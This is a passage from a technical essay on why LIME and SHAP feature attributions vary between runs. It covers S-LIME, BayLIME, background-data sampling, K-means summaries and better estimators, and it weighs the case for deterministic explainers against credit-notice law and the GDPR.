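Some later methods do not draw inputs at random. DLIME uses existing records, and *Green LIME* (2025) chooses artificial inputs according to an experimental design. S-LIME still draws inputs at random but tests whether it has drawn enough.

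S-LIME starts with a modest sample, such as 1,000 artificial inputs, and lets Lasso add features one at a time. Before it accepts a feature, it compares the two leading candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their correlations with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain, and let s² be the variance of the difference between them for a single input. S-LIME accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

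where n is the number of inputs and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a second run would give the same order, and both runs have sampling error. If the gap is too small, the program calculates how many inputs it would need for a gap of that size to pass, draws them and starts again.

The same arithmetic applies to the coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28. Their gap of 0.02 is a third of 0.06, the standard error of the difference between two runs, but it needs to be 1.645 times that error. Reducing the error enough takes about 24 times as many inputs, or roughly 122,000 instead of 5,000. The wrong order would then appear in about 1% of runs.

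Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on two medical datasets, using a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features and a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time). For each dataset they chose 50 test cases, explained each case 20 times and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs.

| Features compared | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
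|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

For sepsis, two runs of LIME ranked the same feature first only 54% of the time. S-LIME did much better, but it could draw up to 10,000 artificial inputs for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, while LIME had 1,000 per run. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from S-LIME's test and how much from the larger samples. The test's advantage is that it uses the extra queries where the order of the features is still in doubt.

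S-LIME needs an upper limit on sample size because some ties never resolve. If two features matter equally, each will rank higher in half of the runs, however large the sample. When the program reaches the limit, it stops testing and reports whichever feature is ahead. The output should show that the two features are tied, but neither LIME's ranked list nor S-LIME's makes this clear.

### Adding prior knowledge

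More samples are not always affordable. In one example from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, a limit of 20 seconds per explanation left time for only about 100 artificial images. BayLIME reduces the variation by combining the sampled estimate with prior knowledge about the coefficients. For a single feature and equal weights, the result is

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha\pi n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha\pi n}{\lambda+\alpha\pi n}\,\hat w_{\text{sample}}$$

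Here μ₀ is the coefficient expected in advance, and λ is the confidence in it. Each of the n artificial inputs has weight π, and α measures how precisely the surrogate fits them. The first part, which comes from the prior, is the same in every run, so only the second varies. As n grows, the prior matters less and the result approaches LIME's.

If the prior counts for two thirds of the result, the standard error of each coefficient in the debt and income example drops from 0.03 to 0.01. But if that prior is zero for both features, the gap between their coefficients also shrinks to a third, so the order still reverses in 32% of runs. This is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found on house-price data, where they repeated each explanation 200 times. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. BayLIME was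 indistinguishable from LIME without an informative prior, but agreement improved with one.

A prior of 0.35 for debt and 0.25 for income would put debt first in almost every run. If someone swapped the two numbers, income would come first just as reliably, even though debt has the larger coefficient in the target quantity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that every Bayesian method depends on its evidence, and that users should take priors from trustworthy sources. That is reasonable, but agreement between runs still isn't evidence that the prior was right.

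One experiment did compare the explanations with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues used road-sign classifiers with a backdoor, a small planted pattern that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. The pattern causes the error, so a good explanation should highlight it. BayLIME's prior came from a detection tool that guesses where the pattern is. On one model, the tool's guess had no overlap with the true pattern, LIME's explanation had a Jaccard index of 0.385 with it, and BayLIME's had 0.406. On the other model, the indices were 0.150 for the tool's guess, 0.599 for LIME and 0.637 for BayLIME. BayLIME improved only slightly on LIME, but its priors were quite poor.

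In the stability tests, the priors came from earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. Those explanations also had random errors, and storing the prior makes those errors repeatable but does not remove them, as with storing the forest in MAPLE.

### Findings since 2025

A survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME that attempted to fix it by 2025, 20 of which address stability. The survey found no standard way to evaluate the variants, and about half had no public code. Many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. The survey's stability category also includes robustness to small edits to the input, so a variant in that category does not necessarily improve agreement between runs.

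Recent measurements of LIME's consistency are mixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten explanations for each of 100 images, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889 for the ten strongest regions. This agreement is fairly high, partly because the strongest regions are the least likely to be tied. Two variants in the same study scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723.

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used the VSI to measure LIME's stability on models that predict the outcomes of business processes. Stability tended to fall as the processes in a dataset became more varied, but the correlation was weak for one type of model (−0.32) and close to zero for the other (−0.09).

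The choice of surrogate also affects how much LIME's explanations vary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear surrogates gave very stable but overly simple explanations, while more flexible surrogates could fit the model better but vary more between runs. Choosing a variant for its stability alone could therefore favour the one that captures the least about the model.

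Testing for the problem now takes fairly little computation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a measure based on how far apart the scores of different features lie across repeated runs, which determines whether their ranking holds. The results for LIME changed little with the number of runs, although five runs overstated the separation between features in one dataset.

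Ignoring this variation can also distort other research. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined whether explanations change when bins replace exact numbers in the data. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but only two of the changes were larger than those from simply rerunning LIME. Without that comparison, all six could have been attributed to the bins. The paper recommends including the comparison with any claim about what alters an explanation.

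In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on German credit data. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Such a change would turn a reason to refuse a loan into a reason to approve it. The width probably accounts for much of this, but coefficients near zero can also change sign between two runs with the same width. Repeating the explanation at each width would show how many of the sign changes came from the random draws.

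## Why SHAP gives different explanations for the same input

To explain a black box, SHAP can randomly sample both the coalitions it evaluates and the past applicants it uses as background data. A new sample of coalitions gives another estimate of the same numbers, but a new sample of applicants changes the numbers being estimated.

### Drawing coalitions

Kernel SHAP, as the SHAP package implements it, starts with the smallest and largest coalitions. It evaluates all coalitions of a given size for as long as the budget allows, then uses the rest of the budget on randomly chosen coalitions. With 16 features and a budget of 200, it can evaluate all 32 coalitions that contain one feature or leave one out. Another 240 contain two features or leave two out, too many for the remaining 168 evaluations, so those go to a random selection.

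*Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) used this budget on the Dry Bean dataset, which describes each bean with 16 measurements. Twenty explanations of the same bean, with identical settings, had an average Jaccard index of 0.74 for the features with nonzero values. The paper names the random coalitions as the probable main cause.

The random sample can also affect which features get a nonzero value. According to the SHAP documentation, Kernel SHAP has kept only ten features by default since version 0.47. When there are more than ten features and some are nearly tied at the cut-off, different samples can lead it to keep different features, as in LIME.

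All of this is estimation error, which shrinks as the budget grows and disappears once the program has evaluated every coalition.

### Drawing background records

The effect of the background is easiest to see in a model that is just a weighted sum of its features. The exact Shapley value of feature i is then

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar b_i)$$

where wᵢ is the feature's weight in the model, xᵢ is the applicant's value and b̄ᵢ is the average value in the background data. Suppose the model adds 0.02 to the risk for every 1,000 of debt, and the applicant owes 15,000. If 100 background records have an average debt of 8,000, debt gets 0.14. If another 100 have an average of 9,000, it gets 0.12. Both answers are exact.

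If debts among past applicants have a standard deviation of 5,000, the average debt in 100 records has a standard error of 500, which gives the attribution a standard error of 0.01. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce either error, but using 400 background records would halve both.

The difference between 0.14 and 0.12 is sampling error if the bank wants to compare the applicant with all past applicants, since each set of 100 is only a sample of them. If the bank defines the explanation relative to one particular set of 100, then 0.14 has no error, and 0.12 is correct for the other set. A bank that never specifies the comparison group can't tell whether the difference is an error.

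SHAP results that software labels "exact" can still depend on a random choice of background data. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual for an implementation in the R language, calls results for up to eight features "exact regarding the selected background data". If the user supplies no background and is explaining more than 200 records, the program draws 200 of them at random to serve as the background. Until September 2025, a bug meant that setting the seed did not fix this choice, according to release notes from ModelOriented (2025), which maintains the package. Before July 2025, the package also reported a standard error of zero for exact results, which was correct for the coalitions but left out the variation from the background.

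The Python package can also hide this variation. By default, its standard tool for tabular data samples the background down to 100 records with a seed of 0. Repeated runs on the same file therefore use the same records and may agree perfectly, but sorting the file differently would select others. Version 0.42 also changed the sampling method, and the documentation warns that the same seed may not reproduce results from earlier versions.

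### How often the reasons change

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary when these draws change. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small trees) and two neural networks (a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer).

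They explained the model's prediction for each person in a held-out fifth of the data five times, using 100 background records, up to 1,024 coalitions and a new explainer seed each time. Comparing every pair of runs gave ten comparisons per person, or 90,000 for each model on Give Me Some Credit. In separate runs, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, while changing the explainer seed had more effect on the two large ones. A bank that has already chosen its model is affected only by the variation from the explainer.

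Hwang and colleagues judged whether two explanations were far apart by comparing them with randomised reference models. For the sizes of the attributions, they used a Dirichlet model, which splits a fixed total of 0.4 randomly among the features and gives most of it to a few. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which shuffles a common ranking and makes large changes less likely than small ones. In both cases, the threshold for counting two explanations as far apart was the lowest typical distance that the reference model produced across a range of settings.

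The results depended heavily on the distance measure. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two explanations, exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons for every dataset and model. But for the FT-Transformer with random background records, the distance between the top-three lists exceeded its threshold in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

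The thresholds explain much of this contrast. With ten features, the Dirichlet formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. If the higher of two attributions falls by 0.02 and the lower rises by 0.02, the distance is 0.028, well below the threshold, but the two features swap places if they were less than 0.04 apart. The top-three test is much stricter. Replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so any change in the set counts as a difference.

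The top-three percentages are therefore the share of comparisons in which the set changed. They don't show that SHAP is less stable than the reference Mallows model. On German Credit the threshold was 0.298, the average distance between two rankings from that model at its least random setting. Since a changed set has a distance between 0.5 and 1, between 30% and 60% of the model's pairs must have different top threes. The figure for SHAP was 28%, which is still a lot for a bank that gives each applicant three reasons.

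Additional runs with larger backgrounds help to separate the two random draws.

| Dataset | Coalitions evaluated | Background records | Comparisons with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | all 256 | 100 | 30% |
| Diabetes | all 256 | all 313 | about 0% |
| German Credit | 1,024 of 65,536 | 100 | 28% |
| German Credit | 1,024 of 65,536 | all 790 | 9–13% |
| Give Me Some Credit | all 1,024 | 100 | 49% |
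| Give Me Some Credit | all 1,024 | 1,600 | 19% |

These results are for the FT-Transformer, though the 9–13% range also covers the multilayer perceptron. On Diabetes, Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition, so the disagreement came from the background and vanished when every run used all the training records. On German Credit, 9–13% disagreement remained even with the full background, and the random coalitions are the obvious cause. The 28% disagreement on German Credit includes both sources, because the coalition seed had no effect.

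The results on Give Me Some Credit show how much the background alone can matter. The program evaluated every coalition, yet the top three features changed in nearly half of the comparisons. Using 16 times as many background records should cut the standard error to a quarter, but the top three still changed in 19% of comparisons. It also raises the number of model queries per borrower from about 100,000 to 1.6 million. Even with 100 records, explaining each of the 9,000 test borrowers once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

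The main reason often changed too, which may matter more to an applicant than a change in the third. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs, and for 67.7% of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. It was much more stable on the smaller datasets, differing in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

Near-ties probably explain the difference between datasets, though Hwang and colleagues did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features for each person. They also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where each explanation kept ten. The sets from different runs had an average Jaccard index of about 0.35, so two runs typically shared about five of their ten features.

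Another way to treat absent features is to fill them with values that are plausible given the features that are present. This changes the target quantity but doesn't by itself remove the sampling. When Hwang and colleagues tried such a method on the Diabetes dataset, two runs had the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons on average, against 77.0% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. The two methods had different sampling settings, so the gain might not come from the change of target.

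### Confident predictions can have unstable reasons

Hwang and colleagues tested whether explanations vary less when a model is confident. They compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the rankings for confident predictions varied more for several types of model.

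A prediction can be confident even when its main reason is uncertain. An applicant with high debt, a low income and missed payments may be a clear refusal, with each problem contributing almost equally. When a confident prediction is close to the average output, its attributions can also all be small, so features with neighbouring ranks differ little.

The model gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This is an extreme case, because the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that each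 made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### K-means makes reruns agree on a different answer

Summarising the background is an obvious way to get consistent explanations. The SHAP documentation suggests K-means for larger problems, as an alternative to a single reference value. K-means sorts the records into K clusters and represents each cluster by its average record, the centroid. The implementation that Hwang and colleagues tested then rounds each value in the centroid to the nearest value in the data. A centroid may therefore have a combination of values that no real applicant had. Kernel SHAP gives larger clusters more weight.

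K-means starts from random positions, so it isn't deterministic, but the explanations based on it varied very little between runs. Hwang and colleagues then compared these explanations with a reference that used all the training records as background and the same number of coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, the K-means explanations were roughly three to eight times further from the reference than those based on random records. The average Euclidean distance was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random records.

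The gap was even larger for the top three reasons. For the decision tree, they differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random records. So a bank that measured only agreement between runs would choose K-means, even though the top three reasons it produced usually differed from those based on all the data.

Averaging the records before querying the model causes the problem. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 when debt is above 10,000 and 0.1 otherwise. A cluster contains four applicants with debts of 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 14,000. The model's average output for them is 0.3, but their average debt is 8,000, so its output for the centroid is 0.1. Every run that finds this cluster replaces the four applicants with the same centroid. This replacement would cause no error if the model were a weighted sum, because its average output for a cluster would equal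 its output for the centroid.

In practice, people use K-means to save queries, and few would choose to compare an applicant with 100 composite people if using the full dataset took no more queries. For these users, the distance from the reference is a real loss of accuracy, although Hwang and colleagues are formally right that it is not necessarily an error, because a summarised background defines its own target quantity.

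The reference is only approximate on German Credit, because even with the full background the program evaluated 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. The comparisons with K-means avoid this problem, since they cover only Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, where the program evaluated every coalition. For the neural networks, some reference runs implied a different model output from the sampled runs, by up to 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so the background can't account for all of the distance in those cases. For tree models the outputs matched apart from rounding, so the decision tree's 89% and 6% are the more reliable evidence.

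### What better estimators improve

Researchers have found better ways to draw both coalitions and background records. Each reduces one part of the variation.

Leverage-score sampling changes how often the program draws coalitions of each size. With 20 features, the original Kernel SHAP takes about 30% of its draws from the 40 coalitions of 1 or 19 features, and fewer than 3% from the 184,756 coalitions of 10 features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead proposes picking a size first, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

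This rule comes from the regression that Kernel SHAP solves. The leverage score of a data point measures how much it can influence a fitted model, and sampling by leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression. For a coalition of s features out of n, Musco and Witter proved that the score is

$$\ell_S=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

or 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. All coalitions of one size together therefore have a total score of 1, whatever the size. They also proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n is enough for a fit almost as good as one that uses every coalition.

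Across eight datasets, their method had about half the squared error of the SHAP package's Kernel SHAP. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of draws, so the gain is about the same as from doubling the draws. Drawing each coalition together with its complement, which the SHAP package already does, reduced the error by a factor of about four or more.

Regression adjustment goes further by estimating only what a simpler model gets wrong. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a surrogate g that predicts v(S) from the features in S. For linear models and decision trees, a program can calculate the surrogate's Shapley values quickly and without sampling. Shapley values are additive, so

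$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

and sampling is needed only for the last term. If the surrogate gives debt 0.19 and the sampled coalitions suggest that this is 0.01 too low, the estimate is 0.20. The closer the surrogate is to v, the smaller the correction and its sampling error. To avoid bias, the program fits the surrogate on some coalitions and calculates the correction on others.

With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree-based version had an average squared error 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than leverage-score sampling's. Its root-mean-square error was about 2.5 and 1.8 times lower, respectively. With few evaluations, the trees fit poorly, so the method does worse than Kernel SHAP.

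Neither method deals with the background. Musco and Witter assume that v is already fixed, and Witter and colleagues ran their tests with one fixed reference record. Kernel SHAP had already evaluated all 1,024 coalitions on Give Me Some Credit, so sampling them better would not have changed the 42.9% disagreement over the leading feature.

Distribution compression improves the choice of background records by selecting a small set of real records whose overall distribution is close to that of the full dataset. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) measure closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the two sets' averages over a family of smooth functions. They prove that the error in v(S) can't exceed this discrepancy times a constant that depends on the model's largest output,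 so a set with a low discrepancy limits the error for every coalition.

For four explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, the selected records reduced the average error by 20–45% compared with random records. The error also varied about half as much between repetitions. Compressing 20,000 records to 128 took less than a second. Clustering did not consistently represent the data better than random selection.

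Hwang and colleagues found a less consistent improvement in rankings. On Give Me Some Credit, compression lowered the share of run pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. The share was slightly higher with compression than with random records on German Credit (4.9% against 4.4%) and Diabetes (7.3% against 5.9%). These findings are compatible with those of Baniecki and colleagues, who mainly measured the size of the errors. Smaller errors reverse the order of fewer pairs of features, but they can still reverse two features that are nearly tied. Compression can also depend on its own random seed, so running it again may select different records.

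## The case for deterministic explainers, and the objections to it

When LIME or SHAP gives a refused applicant different reasons on different runs, the obvious remedy is an explainer that always gives the same ones. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The model, the input and the prediction are the same in every run.
2. Nobody can rely on two conflicting explanations of the same prediction.
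3. People act on the explanations they receive.
4. An explainer should therefore give one explanation for each prediction.

Sokol and Flach write that contradictory explanations of the same event "should be avoided". Zafar and Khan (2021) argue that this matters most in critical fields such as healthcare. They do so in *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, a longer version of their DLIME paper.

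Even if all the premises are true, they don't quite show that an explainer must be deterministic, because a randomised one whose errors are too small to change any of its reasons would also give people one explanation to rely on.

### Practical reasons for wanting one answer

Suppose a model flags a hospital patient as at high risk of sepsis. The explainer names heart rate as the main reason in the evening and white blood cell count the next morning, although the patient's data haven't changed. Zafar and Khan warn that inconsistent explanations can reduce healthcare practitioners' trust in the model. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because they tested DLIME with computed measures of stability and quality, not with practitioners. Less trust isn't always bad, because if the two features contribute almost equally, a doctor who sees them swap places learns that neither is clearly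 the main reason.

A refused applicant may use the reasons to decide what to change before applying again. In the German Credit example from Hwang and colleagues, one run pointed to the size and duration of the loan and another to savings and the checking account. An applicant given the first list might ask for a smaller loan, while one given the second might spend a year saving. Sokol and Flach note that people prefer explanations they can act on, such as paying back a loan, to ones they can do nothing about, such as their age.

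A deterministic explainer would give the applicant one plan instead of two, but the plan might not work. A feature attribution compares her with the background data and doesn't show what change would reverse the decision. For example, debt could have the largest attribution even though paying it all off would only lower her predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.6, which is still too high if the bank refuses everyone above 0.5.

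An auditor wants to be able to repeat a result. If the explainer is randomised, she also needs the seed, which is easy to store. But a rerun with the same seed only confirms that the bank ran the program it claims to have run. If another seed gives different reasons, she needs many more runs to find out whether the bank's reasons were typical.

Developers face a similar problem when they compare two versions of a model, because a change in the explanations could come from the new version or from the random draws. Using the same seed for both versions helps, since the explainer then probes them with the same artificial inputs and part of the sampling error cancels out. With a deterministic explainer, developers don't have to consider sampling error at all. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) opposes deterministic output from language models, but grants that it is valuable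 for debugging and for testing new versions of software.

Randomness also lets people rerun an explainer until it gives an explanation they like. Suppose an applicant's age is among the top three reasons in 80% of runs, and the bank would rather not mention it. An employee who tries ten seeds has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one list without age. That list would be a genuine output of the program, and nobody outside the bank would see the others. A deterministic explainer prevents this. So does a published rule for choosing the seed, such as using the application number, if somebody checks that the bank follows it.

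### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule requires the principal reasons. It sets no particular number, but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. For decisions based on a credit score, the interpretation accepts several methods of selecting the reasons, and these methods can produce different lists for the same person.

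*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains how specific a lender's reasons must be. A lender can't write only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

A notice of this kind hides some of the variation between runs. Two runs that give the same four reasons in a different order support the same notice. If only one run includes debt, the other may leave out a principal reason. The legal problem would then be inaccuracy, which a deterministic explainer would cause in every notice if it always left out debt.

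The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing insufficient (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

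According to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the customer may ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company can't meet its duty to explain these with a complex formula or a detailed step-by-step description, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the company's actual assessment differed from the one it reported to her, it must explain the actual one. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* notes that the Court also thought it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. LIME and SHAP don't directly provide that information, whether or not their output is repeatable.

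Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these rules requires an explainer to give the same reasons on a second run. A lawyer could argue that the duty in C-203/22 includes some repeatability, because nobody can effectively challenge a reason that changes whenever the company reruns its software. But that argument would support explanations that rarely change, which a randomised explainer with a large enough sample could also provide.

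### A fixed explainer does not fix the model

The premise that the model stays the same is true of two runs on one afternoon, but organisations retrain their models over time. Very different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call model multiplicity. *But Are You Sure?* asks how anyone can tell which explanation of the data is correct if competing models each provide a different one.

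Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, tested this with 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of the penalty that keeps coefficients small. For a given training set and penalty, this kind of model has only one best solution, and SHAP's explanation of it is deterministic, so anyone who repeated the work would get the same models and explanations.

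Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak penalties. But the choice of penalty affected which genes SHAP ranked highest. A gene counted as reliable if it reached the top 50 in at least 70% of the divisions. Twenty-one genes were reliable across the whole range of penalties, seven only under the strongest penalties, and four only under the weak ones.

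The disagreement was much greater in a reconstruction of a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation. Bensmail trained this method 20 times on different random selections from 915 tumour samples, with 22,835 genes per sample, and listed the top 50 genes for each model. Lists from two models, computed on the same 40 patients, had an average Jaccard index of 0.108, or about ten shared genes. Lists from a single model, computed on two separate groups of 40 patients, had an index of 0.887, or about 47 shared genes. Randomness in the explainer would have lowered both figures, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the models. These models differed more in accuracy, though, than the ones that distinguished tumours from normal tissue.

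How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A refused applicant wants to know why one particular model refused her, and other models don't change the answer. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter in tumours could be misled by a perfectly repeatable explanation of one model, because it would look like a stable finding about tumours.

### Several explanations can be correct at once

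Two different explanations of a prediction don't always conflict. Sokol and Flach describe an applicant with three current loans who can't have a new one until she pays one back. Paying back any of the three would be enough, so an explanation that names the first loan and one that names the third are both correct. A decision can also have several sufficient reasons, and two SHAP explanations with different background data can both be exact.

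The premise that at least one of two conflicting explanations is wrong holds when both estimate the same quantity. An example is two runs of SHAP that differ only in the coalitions they sampled but disagree about which feature contributed most.

Even when several explanations are correct, there is a case for choosing between them by a fixed rule. Sokol and Flach suggest that the applicant would find the most recent loan the most natural reason. A program that always names the most recent loan treats all applicants alike, whereas one that chooses at random might name the car loan to one applicant and the mortgage to another in the same position. Under the fixed rule, though, the applicant still doesn't learn about the other two loans, and one of them may be much cheaper to pay off. That is a good objection to naming only one loan, but not to determinism, because an explainer that lists all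 three every time is also deterministic, and it is more useful.

### A fixed answer can be consistently wrong

An explainer can be wrong because its answers vary or because they are off target on average. The usual measure of total error combines the two:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the difference between an explainer's average answer and the target quantity. Suppose the exact contribution of debt is 0.20. A randomised explainer with no bias and a standard error of 0.03 has a mean squared error of 0.0009. A deterministic explainer that always returns 0.25 has no variance, but its bias of 0.05 gives it a mean squared error of 0.0025. It would need a bias below 0.03 to be more accurate than the randomised explainer. Using four times as many samples would halve the randomised explainer's standard error, and the deterministic one would then need a bias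 below 0.015.

Random error is also easier to notice. Ten runs with different seeds show roughly how much the answers vary, whereas the deterministic explainer returns 0.25 every time. Finding its error requires comparison with a more accurate method, such as exact Shapley values calculated for a few applicants. When Hwang and colleagues summarised SHAP's background with K-means, the reruns agreed closely, and only a comparison with the full training data showed how much the reasons had changed.

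This objection applies to inaccurate shortcuts, whether or not they are deterministic. An exact Shapley calculation for the bank's four features has no bias and no variance. Randomised explainers can also be biased, as LIME is when its neighbourhood is too wide.

Zafar and Khan acknowledge that setting a seed removes LIME's random behaviour. They still object that the artificial inputs can differ significantly from the original data and so make the explanation misleading. This objection concerns fidelity, so part of their case for DLIME depends on real records being an improvement over artificial inputs, rather than on determinism.

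### Settings can be chosen for convenience too

A bank with a deterministic explainer has no seed to change, but it can still change the settings. If the explainer allows five choices for the number of clusters and four ways of scaling the features, an employee can produce up to 20 lists of reasons for one applicant and pick the most convenient. This may be harder to detect than a search through seeds, because the employee can easily think of a reason to prefer five clusters to four but can't justify preferring seed 43 to seed 42.

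The choice of settings can also determine the result unintentionally. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the LIME explanations of 100 models and picked ten genes for further study. Each researcher did this twice with the same patients, using a range of penalties centred on strong ones and then a range centred on weak ones. The two lists shared 6.8 genes on average. They shared only 2.4 of ten when the researchers excluded 25 genes that are important under both strong and weak penalties, which a researcher might regard as known biology. More than 80% of the researchers reported the gene HMGCS2 with the first range, and none did with the second. The models' average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points between the two ranges.

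The range of penalties is a training setting, but explainer settings such as LIME's kernel width can also change the reasons. A bank can prevent deliberate searches by fixing all settings, including the seed, before it sees any applications and using them for everyone. A deterministic explainer has no seed to fix, which is a modest advantage.

### Drawing enough samples

A user can also keep the randomness and draw enough samples to make its effect negligible. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) examines how well this works for a method that measures a neural network's reliance on a human concept, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. The method reads the network's internals, so it isn't a black-box explainer, but it also depends on a random sample.

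The user collects some images with stripes, typically a few dozen, and the program adds N random images from the training data. It records how one layer of the network responds to each image, then fits a linear classifier that separates the striped images from the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction that leads most directly from the random side of the classifier's boundary to the striped side. For each zebra image, the program calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the step would raise that output.

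A new set of random images gives a new vector and possibly a new score. As Wenkmann and Garreau point out, a user might get 0.7 in one run, which suggests that stripes favour "zebra", and 0.5 in the next, which suggests no consistent effect. All the images here are existing data, so avoiding artificial inputs would not remove this variation.

Larger samples do make the vector itself more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of random images roughly halves it. Their results on images, text, tabular data and models that combine images with text were consistent with this. They also recommend calculating the vector more simply, as the difference between the average striped image and the average random image in that layer. In their comparison on tabular data, this method gave the most stable vectors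 for a given amount of computing time.

In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as the sample size N grew, because the score counts only whether each effect is positive and some effects are close to zero. Suppose a step towards stripes clearly raises the output for 50% of zebra images, clearly lowers it for 30%, and makes no difference to the other 20%. A larger N makes the error in the concept vector smaller, but even a tiny error can make all of that last group count as positive or none of it, so the score can still jump between 0.7 and 0.5.

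Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several runs. With 2,000 random images, for example, 20 runs of 100 images each should give a more stable score than one run with all 2,000. In the zebra example, the average would settle near 0.6. This number would be repeatable, but it wouldn't show that stripes make no difference to a fifth of the images.

### Reporting the spread

Another proposal is to keep the randomness and report how much the answers vary. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give an interval for each feature's contribution. In the version for LIME, the black box's output on an artificial input equals the surrogate's output plus an error:

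$$f(x_i)=g(z_i)+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_i}\right)$$

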